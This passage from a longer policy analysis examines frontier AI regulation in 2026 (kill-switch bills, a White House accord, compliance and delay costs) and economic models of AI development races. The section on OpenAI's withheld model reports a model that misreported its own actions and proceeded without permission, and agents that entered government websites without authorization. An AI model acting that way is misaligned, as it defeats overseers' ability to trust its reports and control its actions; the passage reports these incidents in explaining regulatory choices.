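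A competing bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system. It would cover systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train. If a company offers such a system to others, the bill would apply only if the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A new system might therefore escape the bill in its first year on sale, when its developer has had the least time to learn how it can fail. The bill would fine companies up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

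### Federal action without a new law

Under President Trump, the federal government opposed most regulation of frontier AI, but its attitude shifted in April 2026. Anthropic had restricted the release of Mythos, a model that reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, the White House then considered reviewing the most capable models before their release. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, wanted such models "released in the wild after they've been proven safe", which would have amounted to approval regulation.

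Trump's June executive order was much weaker. It set up a voluntary framework for companies to show the government their models before release. The government can get access up to 30 days ahead, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Separately, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

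The government soon also acted without a company's consent. On June 12 it issued an export-control directive that blocked anyone who was not a US citizen from using Anthropic's advanced models Mythos and Fable. Anthropic withdrew both models until July 1, according to Lawfare. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

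A company can't plan for this kind of review as it can for California's reporting duties. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information. Publishing the criteria might shorten reviews, as it did for heart devices at the FDA.

In September the government returned to voluntary promises. Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The Accord has four parts:

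- controls to monitor what models can do and how they behave, both in training and in use
- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an outside auditor to check them again
- an independent committee of the company's board to receive the reports and make sure that problems get fixed

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The document suggests that turning its steps into law may eventually make sense. The Accord sets no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and which standards they will use, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). If companies can choose their own auditors, they could comply cheaply by picking undemanding ones.

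On paper, though, the Accord goes further than SB 53, which requires neither an outside auditor nor a board committee. If the signatories keep their promises, they will already have paid for much of what the FRONTIER Act would require of large developers, so the bill would add little to their costs. A developer that had not signed would bear the full cost.

### What the paperwork costs

In 2023, The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, published an estimate of what the EU AI Act would cost developers of general-purpose models. The estimate was based on a draft of the Act that negotiators later changed.

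| | Model trained with 10^24 operations | Model trained with 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Total investment | €61 million | €2 billion |
| Cost of compliance | €0.82 million | €1.41 million |
| Compliance as a share of investment | 1.34% | 0.07% |

The larger project costs about 33 times as much, but its compliance cost is only 1.7 times as high. If compliance cost rises linearly between the two, every developer pays about €800,000 plus roughly 30 cents for every €1,000 invested. Compliance in this estimate is therefore mostly a fixed cost.

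The final law removes much of that disadvantage. Its stricter duties normally begin at 10^25 operations, so the developer that would have paid 1.34% now has only the lighter duties for all general-purpose models, such as documenting how the model works. The European Commission can still designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but otherwise the threshold exempts the companies for which the stricter duties would cost the most relative to their size.

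The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, argues that official estimates of what AI laws cost are too low. This is plausible because estimators can count the reports a bill requires, but can't as easily predict how many hours lawyers will spend on a vague phrase or how often engineers will have to stop work to answer an auditor. The GDPR surveys described earlier put the cost of compliance at $70 million for the largest companies, more than 40 times The Future Society's higher figure. However, the GDPR covers all of a company's personal data, while the AI laws cover only a few models.

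The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI. The estimate is of almost no use for working out what a developer would spend on compliance.

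The FRONTIER Act's verification and auditing could cost far more than The Future Society's figures. Even if a very large developer employed 50 people on compliance at $500,000 each and paid another $25 million for its auditor and verifier, the total of $50 million would be only 0.07% of $70 billion in revenue.

The same compliance cost could be a serious expense for a company that only just qualifies as large, having spent $1 billion on AI and earned $50 million in revenue over three years. That is about $333 million in spending and $17 million in revenue a year. Paying $5 million a year for compliance would take 30% of its revenue but add only 1.5% to its AI spending. Investors who already cover $333 million a year would probably cover the extra $5 million, but a company that had to fund itself from sales could not.

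Government fees add a little to the cost of compliance. New York will charge large developers for the cost of administering its law, and the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would charge them for its registration system. The bill does not specify how to divide that cost among companies. An equal fee for each company would burden the smaller ones more than a fee based on revenue would.

### What a month's wait costs

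A delay can cost a leading developer far more than these compliance costs. OpenAI's revenue was running at nearly $70 billion a year in late September 2026, according to a headline on NDTV Profit. Suppose a new model would raise a company's revenue from that level by 10%, or $7 billion a year. Each month of delay would cost the company about $583 million in sales, or $19 million a day. At that rate, the lost sales would match The Future Society's figure of €1.41 million in about two hours, and the $70 million that the largest companies reportedly spent on the GDPR in less than four days.

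A delay reduces profit by less than it reduces sales, because the company also saves the cost of running the model. If running the model costs 40% of the new revenue, a month's delay reduces profit by $350 million. Some customers may simply buy a month later, which would reduce the loss. But if the company will replace the model on a fixed date, starting late leaves fewer months to sell it. The company also loses more if customers sign up with a rival during the delay, so the loss depends partly on whether rivals have to wait too.

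A smaller company loses fewer dollars from a delay but the same share of its revenue. With $1 billion in revenue and the same 10% gain, it would lose about $8.3 million a month. Delay therefore doesn't favor large companies as automatically as fixed costs do, though a large company can usually borrow more easily while it waits.

The table applies the example to periods from the current rules and the events of 2026, assuming that each period delays sales by its full length.

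| Cause of delay | Length | Sales lost in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing under the EU code | 20 business days | $540 million |
| Early access for the US government | 30 days | $580 million |
| A withdrawal as long as Anthropic's in June 2026 | 19 days | $360 million |
| Provisional order under the FRONTIER Act | 45 days | $860 million |

A developer can avoid much of the delay from testing by giving outside evaluators a nearly finished model while its own staff are still working on safety and preparing the launch. If the evaluators need four weeks and the developer needed three anyway, the rule adds one week, which costs about $134 million in the example. A developer that finds a serious fault will lose more time, but it might have wanted to fix the fault even without the rule.

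An unexpected order is harder to absorb, because it can arrive after a company has launched the model and customers have built products on it. Those customers may then keep a second supplier in case there is another order. This would lower switching costs and help followers, even those subject to the same orders.

Some of the fines are also small compared with the extra sales from an early release. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that released a model without the required report could owe $1 million a day while making an extra $19 million a day in sales. The fine for defying an emergency order, $10 million a day, is also less than the extra sales, although the government could count several violations at once and prosecute a willful one as a crime. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue would be $2.1 billion for this company, or about three and a half months of the extra sales.

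A four-week delay would also have wiped out the shortest recent lead on Epoch AI's index and used up more than a quarter of the longest completed one. For a developer whose model already trails the best, such a delay may mean losing the chance to sell it before a cheaper open-weight model catches up.

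## How does a rule that binds every developer change the race?

A developer loses less from a delay when its rivals have to wait too. A rule that binds every developer can even raise their profits if they are in a race to the bottom, where each releases too early even though all would do better if they all waited.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early model of the problem, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI and each can go faster by skimping on safety. Adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can make a disaster more likely, especially if winning depends more on taking risks than on skill. Knowing more about each other's progress also increases the danger. Each team chooses how careful to be only once, so it can't respond to what a rival does. In 2026, several economists returned to the problem with models that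 include release dates, liability and market share.

### Two firms with untested models

Choi and colleagues model two identical firms, each with an AI model that may be unsafe. A firm can release its model in the first of two periods, or spend that period testing it and release it in the second. The unit of profit is what a safe model earns in one period with the whole market to itself. Five quantities matter:

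- λ is the chance that a firm's model is unsafe.
- L is the firm's liability if its unsafe model causes an accident while it has the whole market.
- ρ is how closely the two models' risks go together, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (both safe or both unsafe).
- δ is the weight of second-period profit compared with first-period profit.
- k is the market share that a firm keeps in the second period if it was alone in the first and its model proved safe. It is always more than half.

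Firms that release in the same period split the market, and each then bears half the liability if its model is unsafe. A firm withdraws an unsafe model after the first accident.

Suppose that testing catches every unsafe model. The two firms together can then expect this result from releasing in the first period:

Es = (1 − λ) − λL

With λ = 0.2 and L = 5, Es is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. The two developers' combined second-period profit is the same whether they release early or wait, so together they are 0.2 better off waiting.

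A single firm also counts the customers it could take from the other. Its gain from pre-emption is

Ep = δ(1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ)(k − ½)

The product of the two middle factors is the chance that both models are safe. A head start helps only if both are safe, because otherwise at most one firm is left in the market. With ρ = 0.5 and δ = 1, that chance is 0.72, so Ep is 0.216 if k is 0.8.

If the rival also releases early, the firms share the first-period loss, and each loses only 0.1 by releasing early. Whatever its rival does, a firm therefore releases early if Ep is above 0.2 and waits if Ep is below 0.1. Between those values, it does best to copy its rival. The table gives one firm's payoff in each case.

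| k | Both release early | Waits while rival releases early | Releases early while rival waits | Both wait | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.224 | 0.456 | 0.44 | Both release early |
| 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.296 | 0.384 | 0.44 | Either both release early or both wait |
| 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.368 | 0.312 | 0.44 | Both wait |

At k = 0.8, each firm earns more by releasing early, whatever the other does. Both therefore release early and earn 0.34 each, though they would earn 0.44 each if both waited. A rule that makes both wait raises each firm's payoff by 29% without giving either an advantage over the other.

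A rule that binds only one firm leaves that firm with a payoff of 0.224 and gives the other firm 0.456. These add up to 0.68, the same total the firms earn when both release early, so the rule only moves profit from one firm to the other. It doesn't make the public safer, because the unbound firm sells its untested model to the whole market instead of half of it.

At k = 0.7 a firm releases early only because it fears its rival will. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by "fear of missing out". A rule may need little enforcement in this case, since a firm that expects its rival to wait has no reason to break it. At k = 0.6 the rule changes nothing, because both firms would wait without it.

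In this example, the firms are certain to race if k is above about 0.78. The threshold is 0.75 if the two models share exactly the same risks and 0.81 if their risks are unrelated. Developers that build their models in similar ways are therefore slightly more likely to race, because there is a higher chance that both products will be safe and compete. Recent leads in model quality have been short, which suggests a fairly low k, but leads in users have lasted longer, which suggests a higher one.

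### Could liability do the same job?

For a single firm, Choi and colleagues find that liability leads to the best release date for society if

L = D / (1 + C)

where D is the total harm from an accident and C is what customers gain from a safe model, beyond the firm's own profit. If customers gain as much as the firm (C = 1) and an accident does harm worth 10, the right liability is 5, the figure in the example. Two firms with k = 0.8 race anyway, so liability that would be right for one firm isn't enough for two.

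High enough liability would make both firms wait. In the example, they might wait if L is above about 5.1 and certainly would if it is above about 6.2. But a company can't pay more than it owns, which limits what liability can do about a catastrophe. Choi and colleagues also suggest public support for open-weight models, which would reduce the first firm's advantage. They think direct regulation may be justified because governments have few other ways to change k or ρ.

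The firms both gain from waiting only if they expect to pay for much of the damage. If L were 3, each would earn 0.54 when both released early and still only 0.44 when both waited, so each firm would earn 0.10 less under a rule, even if the public gained far more. Developers that expect to pay little after a disaster therefore have good reason to oppose a rule that developers with more at stake would welcome.

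### When each firm waits for the other

Firms can also release too late. Suppose the two models share the same risk (ρ = 1), the chance that they are unsafe is 0.24, and testing catches only three-quarters of unsafe models. Liability is still 5, k is 0.6 and δ is 1.

Each firm earns 0.16 if both release early and 0.1175 if both wait. If only one releases early, it earns 0.016, while its rival waits to see what happens and earns 0.304. Each firm therefore earns more by waiting, whatever the other does, so both wait and nobody learns what only real use would reveal. Makers of the first medical devices of their kind faced a similar problem, because they paid to establish the tests that later applicants copied.

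A rule that makes both firms wait can't help here, because they are already waiting. Better tests would help, and so would a payment from the follower to the firm that releases first. One early release gives the pair as much profit as two, so both firms could gain from this payment. But if customers benefit as much as the firm does and an accident would do harm worth more than about 11, society is better off if both wait.

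The rule's effect may also depend on how it makes firms wait. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, argues that a well-chosen minimum safety standard can prevent early release, but that a fixed waiting period makes products worse because firms can't change a model during the review and so would submit it sooner, in a less finished state. That doesn't follow from Qi's own profit formula. A three-month wait lowers the profit from every submission date by the same proportion, so firms should submit when they would otherwise have released, and release three months later. The wait would then leave the model's quality unchanged unless someone used the three months to find faults and the developer fixed them.

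### Eighteen months or 69

The firms in Choi and colleagues' model choose one release date. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a longer race, in which three laboratories decide how much of their computing to devote to making their AI more capable. The race starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this takes 18 months when the laboratories race and 69 months under a common rule.

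| | Computing spent on capability research | Length (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three under a common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Three under a common rule, with no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

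The 18 months is an assumption that Gan took, along with the 75% chance of catastrophe, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories would spend half their computing on capability research, and then set the strength of competition at the level that would make them do so. At that level, a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a given rival to the commercial prize by 2.5. The 69 months is the model's output, but it depends on all of these inputs.

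To see why the gap is so large, consider what would persuade a laboratory to accept one more month of delay. Under a common rule, the month has to reduce the total hazard by only r, the monthly discount rate, because nobody loses ground to a rival. A racing laboratory wants a reduction of at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of laboratories, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to lose. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the racing laboratory wants a reduction of about 8.3%, which is 33 times as much. The first term is three times r because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. The second term, which is ten times as large as the first, comes from competition for the prize.

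Delay helps in this model only because safety research continues in the meantime. Gan assumes that each month of research cuts the remaining hazard by about 8%. If safety research achieved nothing, going slower would just expose people to dangerous systems for longer, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the laboratories down. The benefit also depends on how dangerous the race is. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% when laboratories race, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

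The rule behind the 69 months would almost stop capability research. It also reflects only the laboratories' gains and losses, so it leaves out patients who would wait four more years for a treatment that advanced AI might have found. A government that weighed the benefits to patients might prefer a shorter delay. The version limited to 12 months is easier to imagine, and it still lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%.

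### One company's restraint

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Qi quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that restraint by one company "wouldn't actually help anyone" if its rivals kept going.

Gan's model supports only part of that argument. If one of the three laboratories cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its computing, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%. With one rival out of contention, each already has about an even chance of the prize, so extra speed adds less. The chance of catastrophe falls substantially, from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve.

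The restrained laboratory bears nearly all of the burden. By Gan's formulas, it would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning would fall from one in three to about one in 80. Few companies would volunteer for that, and investors might stop those that tried.

Gan also applies the model to the voluntary White House Accord. The Accord doesn't limit how fast its signatories develop AI, so in the model it doesn't slow the race. It could make the race less dangerous if the audits led companies to do more safety work. Gan tests this by raising the share of computing that every laboratory devotes to safety from 5% to 25%. The laboratories respond by racing faster, but the chance of catastrophe still falls from 75% to 54%. The Accord requires no such increase, so the result is a guess at what it might achieve if the companies took it very seriously.

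If every laboratory published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and in the model all would slow to the pace of the common rule. But real companies would publish late or keep their best ideas secret, and foreign rivals would read whatever they did publish. Gan treats the result as a benchmark, and relying on it as a policy would be risky.

### When firms can slow down by themselves

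In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI voiced support. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when firms could keep to a slower pace without a government forcing them to.

The model's two firms can change speed at any time, from a complete stop (0) to full speed (1). Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster that ends both firms' profits is possible only if at least one firm's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises.

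The result depends on h, an average measure of the disaster risk that racing brings:

- If h is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and lasting restraint is not.
- If h is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and restraint are stable.
- If h is above (1 − g)α, restraint is stable and constant racing is not.

The lower limit is the extra profit growth the firms get when both race instead of keeping pace with safety. If the risk is smaller than that, they would rather race together than slow down together. The upper limit is the profit growth one firm gives up by slowing down alone. If the risk is larger than that, a firm at the front would sometimes slow down even if its rival kept racing.

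In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is ½, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. They set h at 0.9, between those limits, where either outcome is stable. If the firms start level with each other and with safety, each earns 0.40 times its initial profit rate when both hold back and about 0.34 times when both race. Both firms prefer mutual restraint, but each will race if it expects the other to.

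A rule could do a lot in that middle range just by giving each firm a reason to expect the other to hold back. Each would then keep to the slower pace as long as the other did, because speeding up would start a race that leaves both worse off. Below the lower limit, a government would have to enforce the rule constantly. It might still want to, because h is compared only with the firms' own profits and leaves out everyone else's losses.

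This differs from Gan's conclusion that laboratories wouldn't keep a voluntary pledge on speed. In Gan's model, each laboratory chooses one research share for the whole period, so it can't punish a rival that breaks the pledge. Real companies can punish a rival if they find out about the breach in time.

A company can hide its progress by using a new model internally before releasing it. Suppose the agreed pace is half of full speed and a company can hide its work for six months. If it secretly works at full speed, it will be three months of full-speed work ahead when its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh show that in the middle range, companies keep to the slower pace only if the delay before a rival notices is short enough. They suggest putting outside evaluators such as METR inside companies to shorten it. Armstrong and colleagues found that information made the race more dangerous, but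 their teams could use it only to decide how much risk to take. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can also use it to check that a rival is keeping to the agreement.

In the model, restraint can also help a follower. A leader that has reached the safety limit moves forward only as fast as safety does, while a firm behind it can safely go at full speed. If safety advances at half of full speed, a follower that is three months of full-speed work behind will catch up in six months. A rule capping the capability of the most advanced models would therefore shrink the leader's advantage. A rule like Gan's, which gives every company the same limit on research spending, would tend to preserve it.

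### How people behave in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han had 338 people play a simple version of the race online (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 2026). Each person played one of two companies and chose Safe or Unsafe each round. Choosing Safe moved a player forward one step, while choosing Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and earned them about 1.4 more points per round, whatever the rival did. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

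The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. But the winner could then lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

A game lasted nine rounds on average. Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each: 9 from the rounds and 50 from the prize. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 points each if the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 if it was 60% and 7 if it was 90%. At the two higher levels, a rule requiring both to choose Safe would have made them much better off. But a player whose rival always chose Safe would be tempted to break away, because one Unsafe choice in nine rounds would win the whole prize, with at most a 10% risk of losing it all.

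The data did not support the main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. Their general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either.

The clearest other pattern was that people followed their rivals. Among players who were level and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This fits the idea that a rule could work partly by assuring each company that the others are being careful, though the experiment didn't test such a rule. The pattern also doesn't prove that one Unsafe choice caused the next, because a player's choices depend on the whole game so far.

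The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for first-round choices. The rules of the game may also explain part of this effect. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humans Are More Diverse* that the player who finished behind faced no risk of a setback, however often they had chosen Unsafe, so a losing player had little reason to be careful. A real developer that is behind can still cause an accident and suffer the consequences.

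### What the models leave out

None of these models includes the cost of complying with the rule. In Choi and colleagues' example, a rule that makes both firms wait is worth 0.10 to each, so a firm that had to spend more than that on paperwork and audits would be better off racing. This is more likely for a small developer than a large one. The models also leave out the possibility that customers would buy more AI if they trusted the testing, as European doctors did with stents. The extra demand would make a common rule more attractive to developers than these results suggest.

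Choi and colleagues, like Gan, assume that the competitors start out identical. When they don't, a company about to lose its lead may want a rule that slows everyone down, while the company about to overtake it may not. The heads of leading companies could therefore support the same slogan but want very different rules, which makes their agreement less reassuring than it looks.

Firms can also vary their safety work more than these models allow. Choi and colleagues leave out how much firms invest in making their AI systems safer, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. A company might use a compulsory wait to fix faults, or it might move its safety staff to the next system, which would make the wait much less valuable to the public.

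Enforcement may be the largest gap. A company that secretly breaks a common rule gains more than it would in a race without the rule, because its rivals are held back. Developers abroad may not have to follow the rule, and Gan leaves them out of the main calculation. Choi and colleagues think that avoiding a global race may require the United States and China to cooperate, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear weapons.

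## What happens when a rule binds some developers and not others?

In the last section's two-company example, a rule that bound only one company moved profit to its rival. Real rules are usually less uneven. They may be stricter for large companies, for one stage of production or in one country. A company may also hold itself to a standard that its rivals don't follow, as OpenAI did in the fall of 2026.

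### The model OpenAI held back

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. No law required OpenAI to withhold the model. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

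OpenAI had already slowed down in August, when it stopped one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites as reasons for concern a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that an upcoming model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. In September OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without authorization.

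The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17, between 17 and 47 days after GPT-6.1 Astra would have. By then Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Google had released Gemini 4 Carbon. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives their scores on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis:

| Model | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 |
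| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 60 |
| GPT-6 Astra, from September | OpenAI | about 57 |

OpenAI's best released model therefore trailed both rivals' models until OpenAI released its successor, which passed only Google's. OpenAI also charged 20% less for the successor than for GPT-6 Astra. But the ranking depends on the test. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the successor beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost.

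If GPT-6.1 Astra would have added 10% to OpenAI's revenue, as in the earlier example, a delay of 17 to 47 days would have cost about $330 million to $900 million in sales. The real loss could be much smaller because OpenAI still launched a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, at its developer conference, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*. Releasing an agent that misreported its own work might also have driven customers away.

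OpenAI says its training pause hurt it competitively, and that it paused without knowing whether other laboratories held themselves to comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). At least one rival also slowed down: Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, though it said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

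OpenAI now wants common standards so that careful companies don't fall behind. It suggests setting limits on capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Even a standard that every company signed might therefore bind them unequally, because a company that improved its models mainly through reasoning could stay under a limit that stopped its rivals.

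### Stricter for the leader than for the entrant

California's SB 53 and the proposed FRONTIER Act put their heaviest duties on the largest developers. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models how a lighter standard could help a newcomer compete with an incumbent that has far more data.

In the model, each question has one answer that is most useful to the customer and another that is safest. A company labels a share α of its training examples with the useful answers and the rest with the safe ones, and its AI learns a blend of the two. If the AI's answers differ too much from the safe ones, the company's reputation suffers. The limit is stricter for the incumbent because regulators and the public watch it more closely. All customers choose whichever AI performs better.

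The *market-entry threshold* is the smallest number of training examples that lets the entrant perform at least as well as the incumbent without breaking its own safety limit.

Let L be the average squared difference between the useful and the safe answers. With unlimited data, a company's performance error is (1 − α)²L and its safety error is α²L. If the safety error can't exceed τ, the lowest performance error the company can reach is

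G = (√L − √τ)²

With L = 1 and τ = 0.64, the incumbent can use useful answers for 80% of its examples, and its error can't fall below G = 0.04, however much data it collects. An entrant with no safety limit can train on useful answers alone, so its error keeps falling toward zero as it collects data and eventually drops below 0.04. The entrant therefore needs only a finite amount of data to match an incumbent with unlimited data.

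When the incumbent's data is limited too, the threshold grows in proportion to the incumbent's data raised to a power c. Using a published estimate of how quickly language models improve with data, Jagadeesan and colleagues find that c falls from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0 as the incumbent's data grows. Their result leaves some constants unspecified. Setting these to one gives the following figures, which show the pattern but aren't realistic amounts of data:

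| Incumbent's examples | Examples the entrant needs |
|---|---|
| 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 580 |
| 10,000 | 3,200 |
| 100,000 | 13,000 |
| Unlimited | 13,000 |

At first both companies mainly lack data, so the entrant needs as much as the incumbent. Later the incumbent learns more slowly, because the safe answers pull its model away from the useful ones, and eventually extra data hardly helps it. A stricter limit on the incumbent makes entry even easier. For example, lowering τ from 0.64 to 0.49 cuts the last figure in the table from 13,000 to about 1,200.

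The entrant's advantage shrinks quickly if it must also meet a safety limit. Each company's limit determines the lowest error it can reach. If the incumbent has unlimited data, halving the gap between these two minimum errors multiplies the data the entrant needs by about 8, or by 15 or more once the gap is small. If both companies face the same limit, no finite amount of data is enough. An equal rule therefore leaves the incumbent's data advantage in place. A lighter rule for the entrant can offset it, but only by letting a less safe product win customers.

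### Do safety and performance conflict?

These results depend on useful answers and safe answers being different. If L were 0.81 instead of 1, with τ still at 0.64, the entrant would need about 760,000 examples, instead of 13,000, to match an incumbent with unlimited data. At an L of 0.64 or below, the safety limit would not restrict the incumbent, and the entrant would gain nothing from avoiding it.

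Safety and usefulness clearly conflict when someone asks for dangerous information. Training a model to be careful can also make it hedge too much. Jain made a similar point about GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which customers want, but it also exceeded its instructions.

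But a customer who lets an agent handle a company's accounts also wants it to report honestly what it did. By that measure, GPT-6.1 Astra's safety failure was also a performance failure, so fixing it should have improved the product. Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not hold for every kind of safety. If one model can do well on every goal, an incumbent with unlimited data can keep all its customers despite stricter scrutiny.

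The model also fits current laws only loosely. SB 53 mostly requires frameworks and reports, which take staff time but don't make an AI model's answers less useful. A rule that required AI models to refuse certain requests would be closer to what Jagadeesan and colleagues describe. Data is also the only resource in their model, while a real entrant at the frontier needs a lot of money and chips too.

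An entrant may also outgrow its lighter rules. Under SB 53, a frontier developer that passes $500 million in annual revenue takes on the large companies' duties the following year. If it won its customers by being less careful, it would have to meet the stricter standard with less data than the incumbent. The model covers only whether a company can enter, not whether it would survive the move to stricter rules.

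### Stricter for one stage of production

For many AI products, one company develops a general-purpose model and a specialist company adapts it for a particular job, such as answering patients' questions. A government could regulate either company or both. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak rule on the specialist alone can make the final product less safe.

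In the simplest version of their model, the developer moves first and builds in a safety level of x. The specialist then raises it to y. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue equals y. Suppose the two companies split it equally. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so their profits are

Developer: ½y − x²

Specialist: ½y − (y − x)²

Without a rule, the specialist adds safety until the cost of adding a little more equals its half of the extra revenue, which happens at 0.25. The developer also adds 0.25 for the same reason, so the final safety level is 0.5 and each company earns 0.1875.

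Suppose a rule requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.4, below the 0.5 it reached without a rule. If the developer contributes nothing, the specialist must supply all 0.4 itself. That costs 0.16, but its revenue is 0.2, so it still makes a small profit and stays in business. The developer earns 0.2 without doing any safety work, compared with 0.1875 before, so it stops investing in safety and the level falls to 0.4.

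Without the rule, the developer couldn't rely on the specialist to make up the difference, because the specialist would have stopped at 0.25 if the developer had added nothing. The rule guarantees 0.4 whatever the developer does.

This table extends the example to other rules:

| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
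| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.4 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.6 for the specialist | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

If the companies split revenue equally, any safety minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist backfires. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer earns more by carrying on as before. A minimum above 0.5 makes the product safer, but the developer then adds just enough to keep the specialist in business and takes nearly all the profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule on the specialist will backfire however the companies split the revenue, as long as each gets a share.

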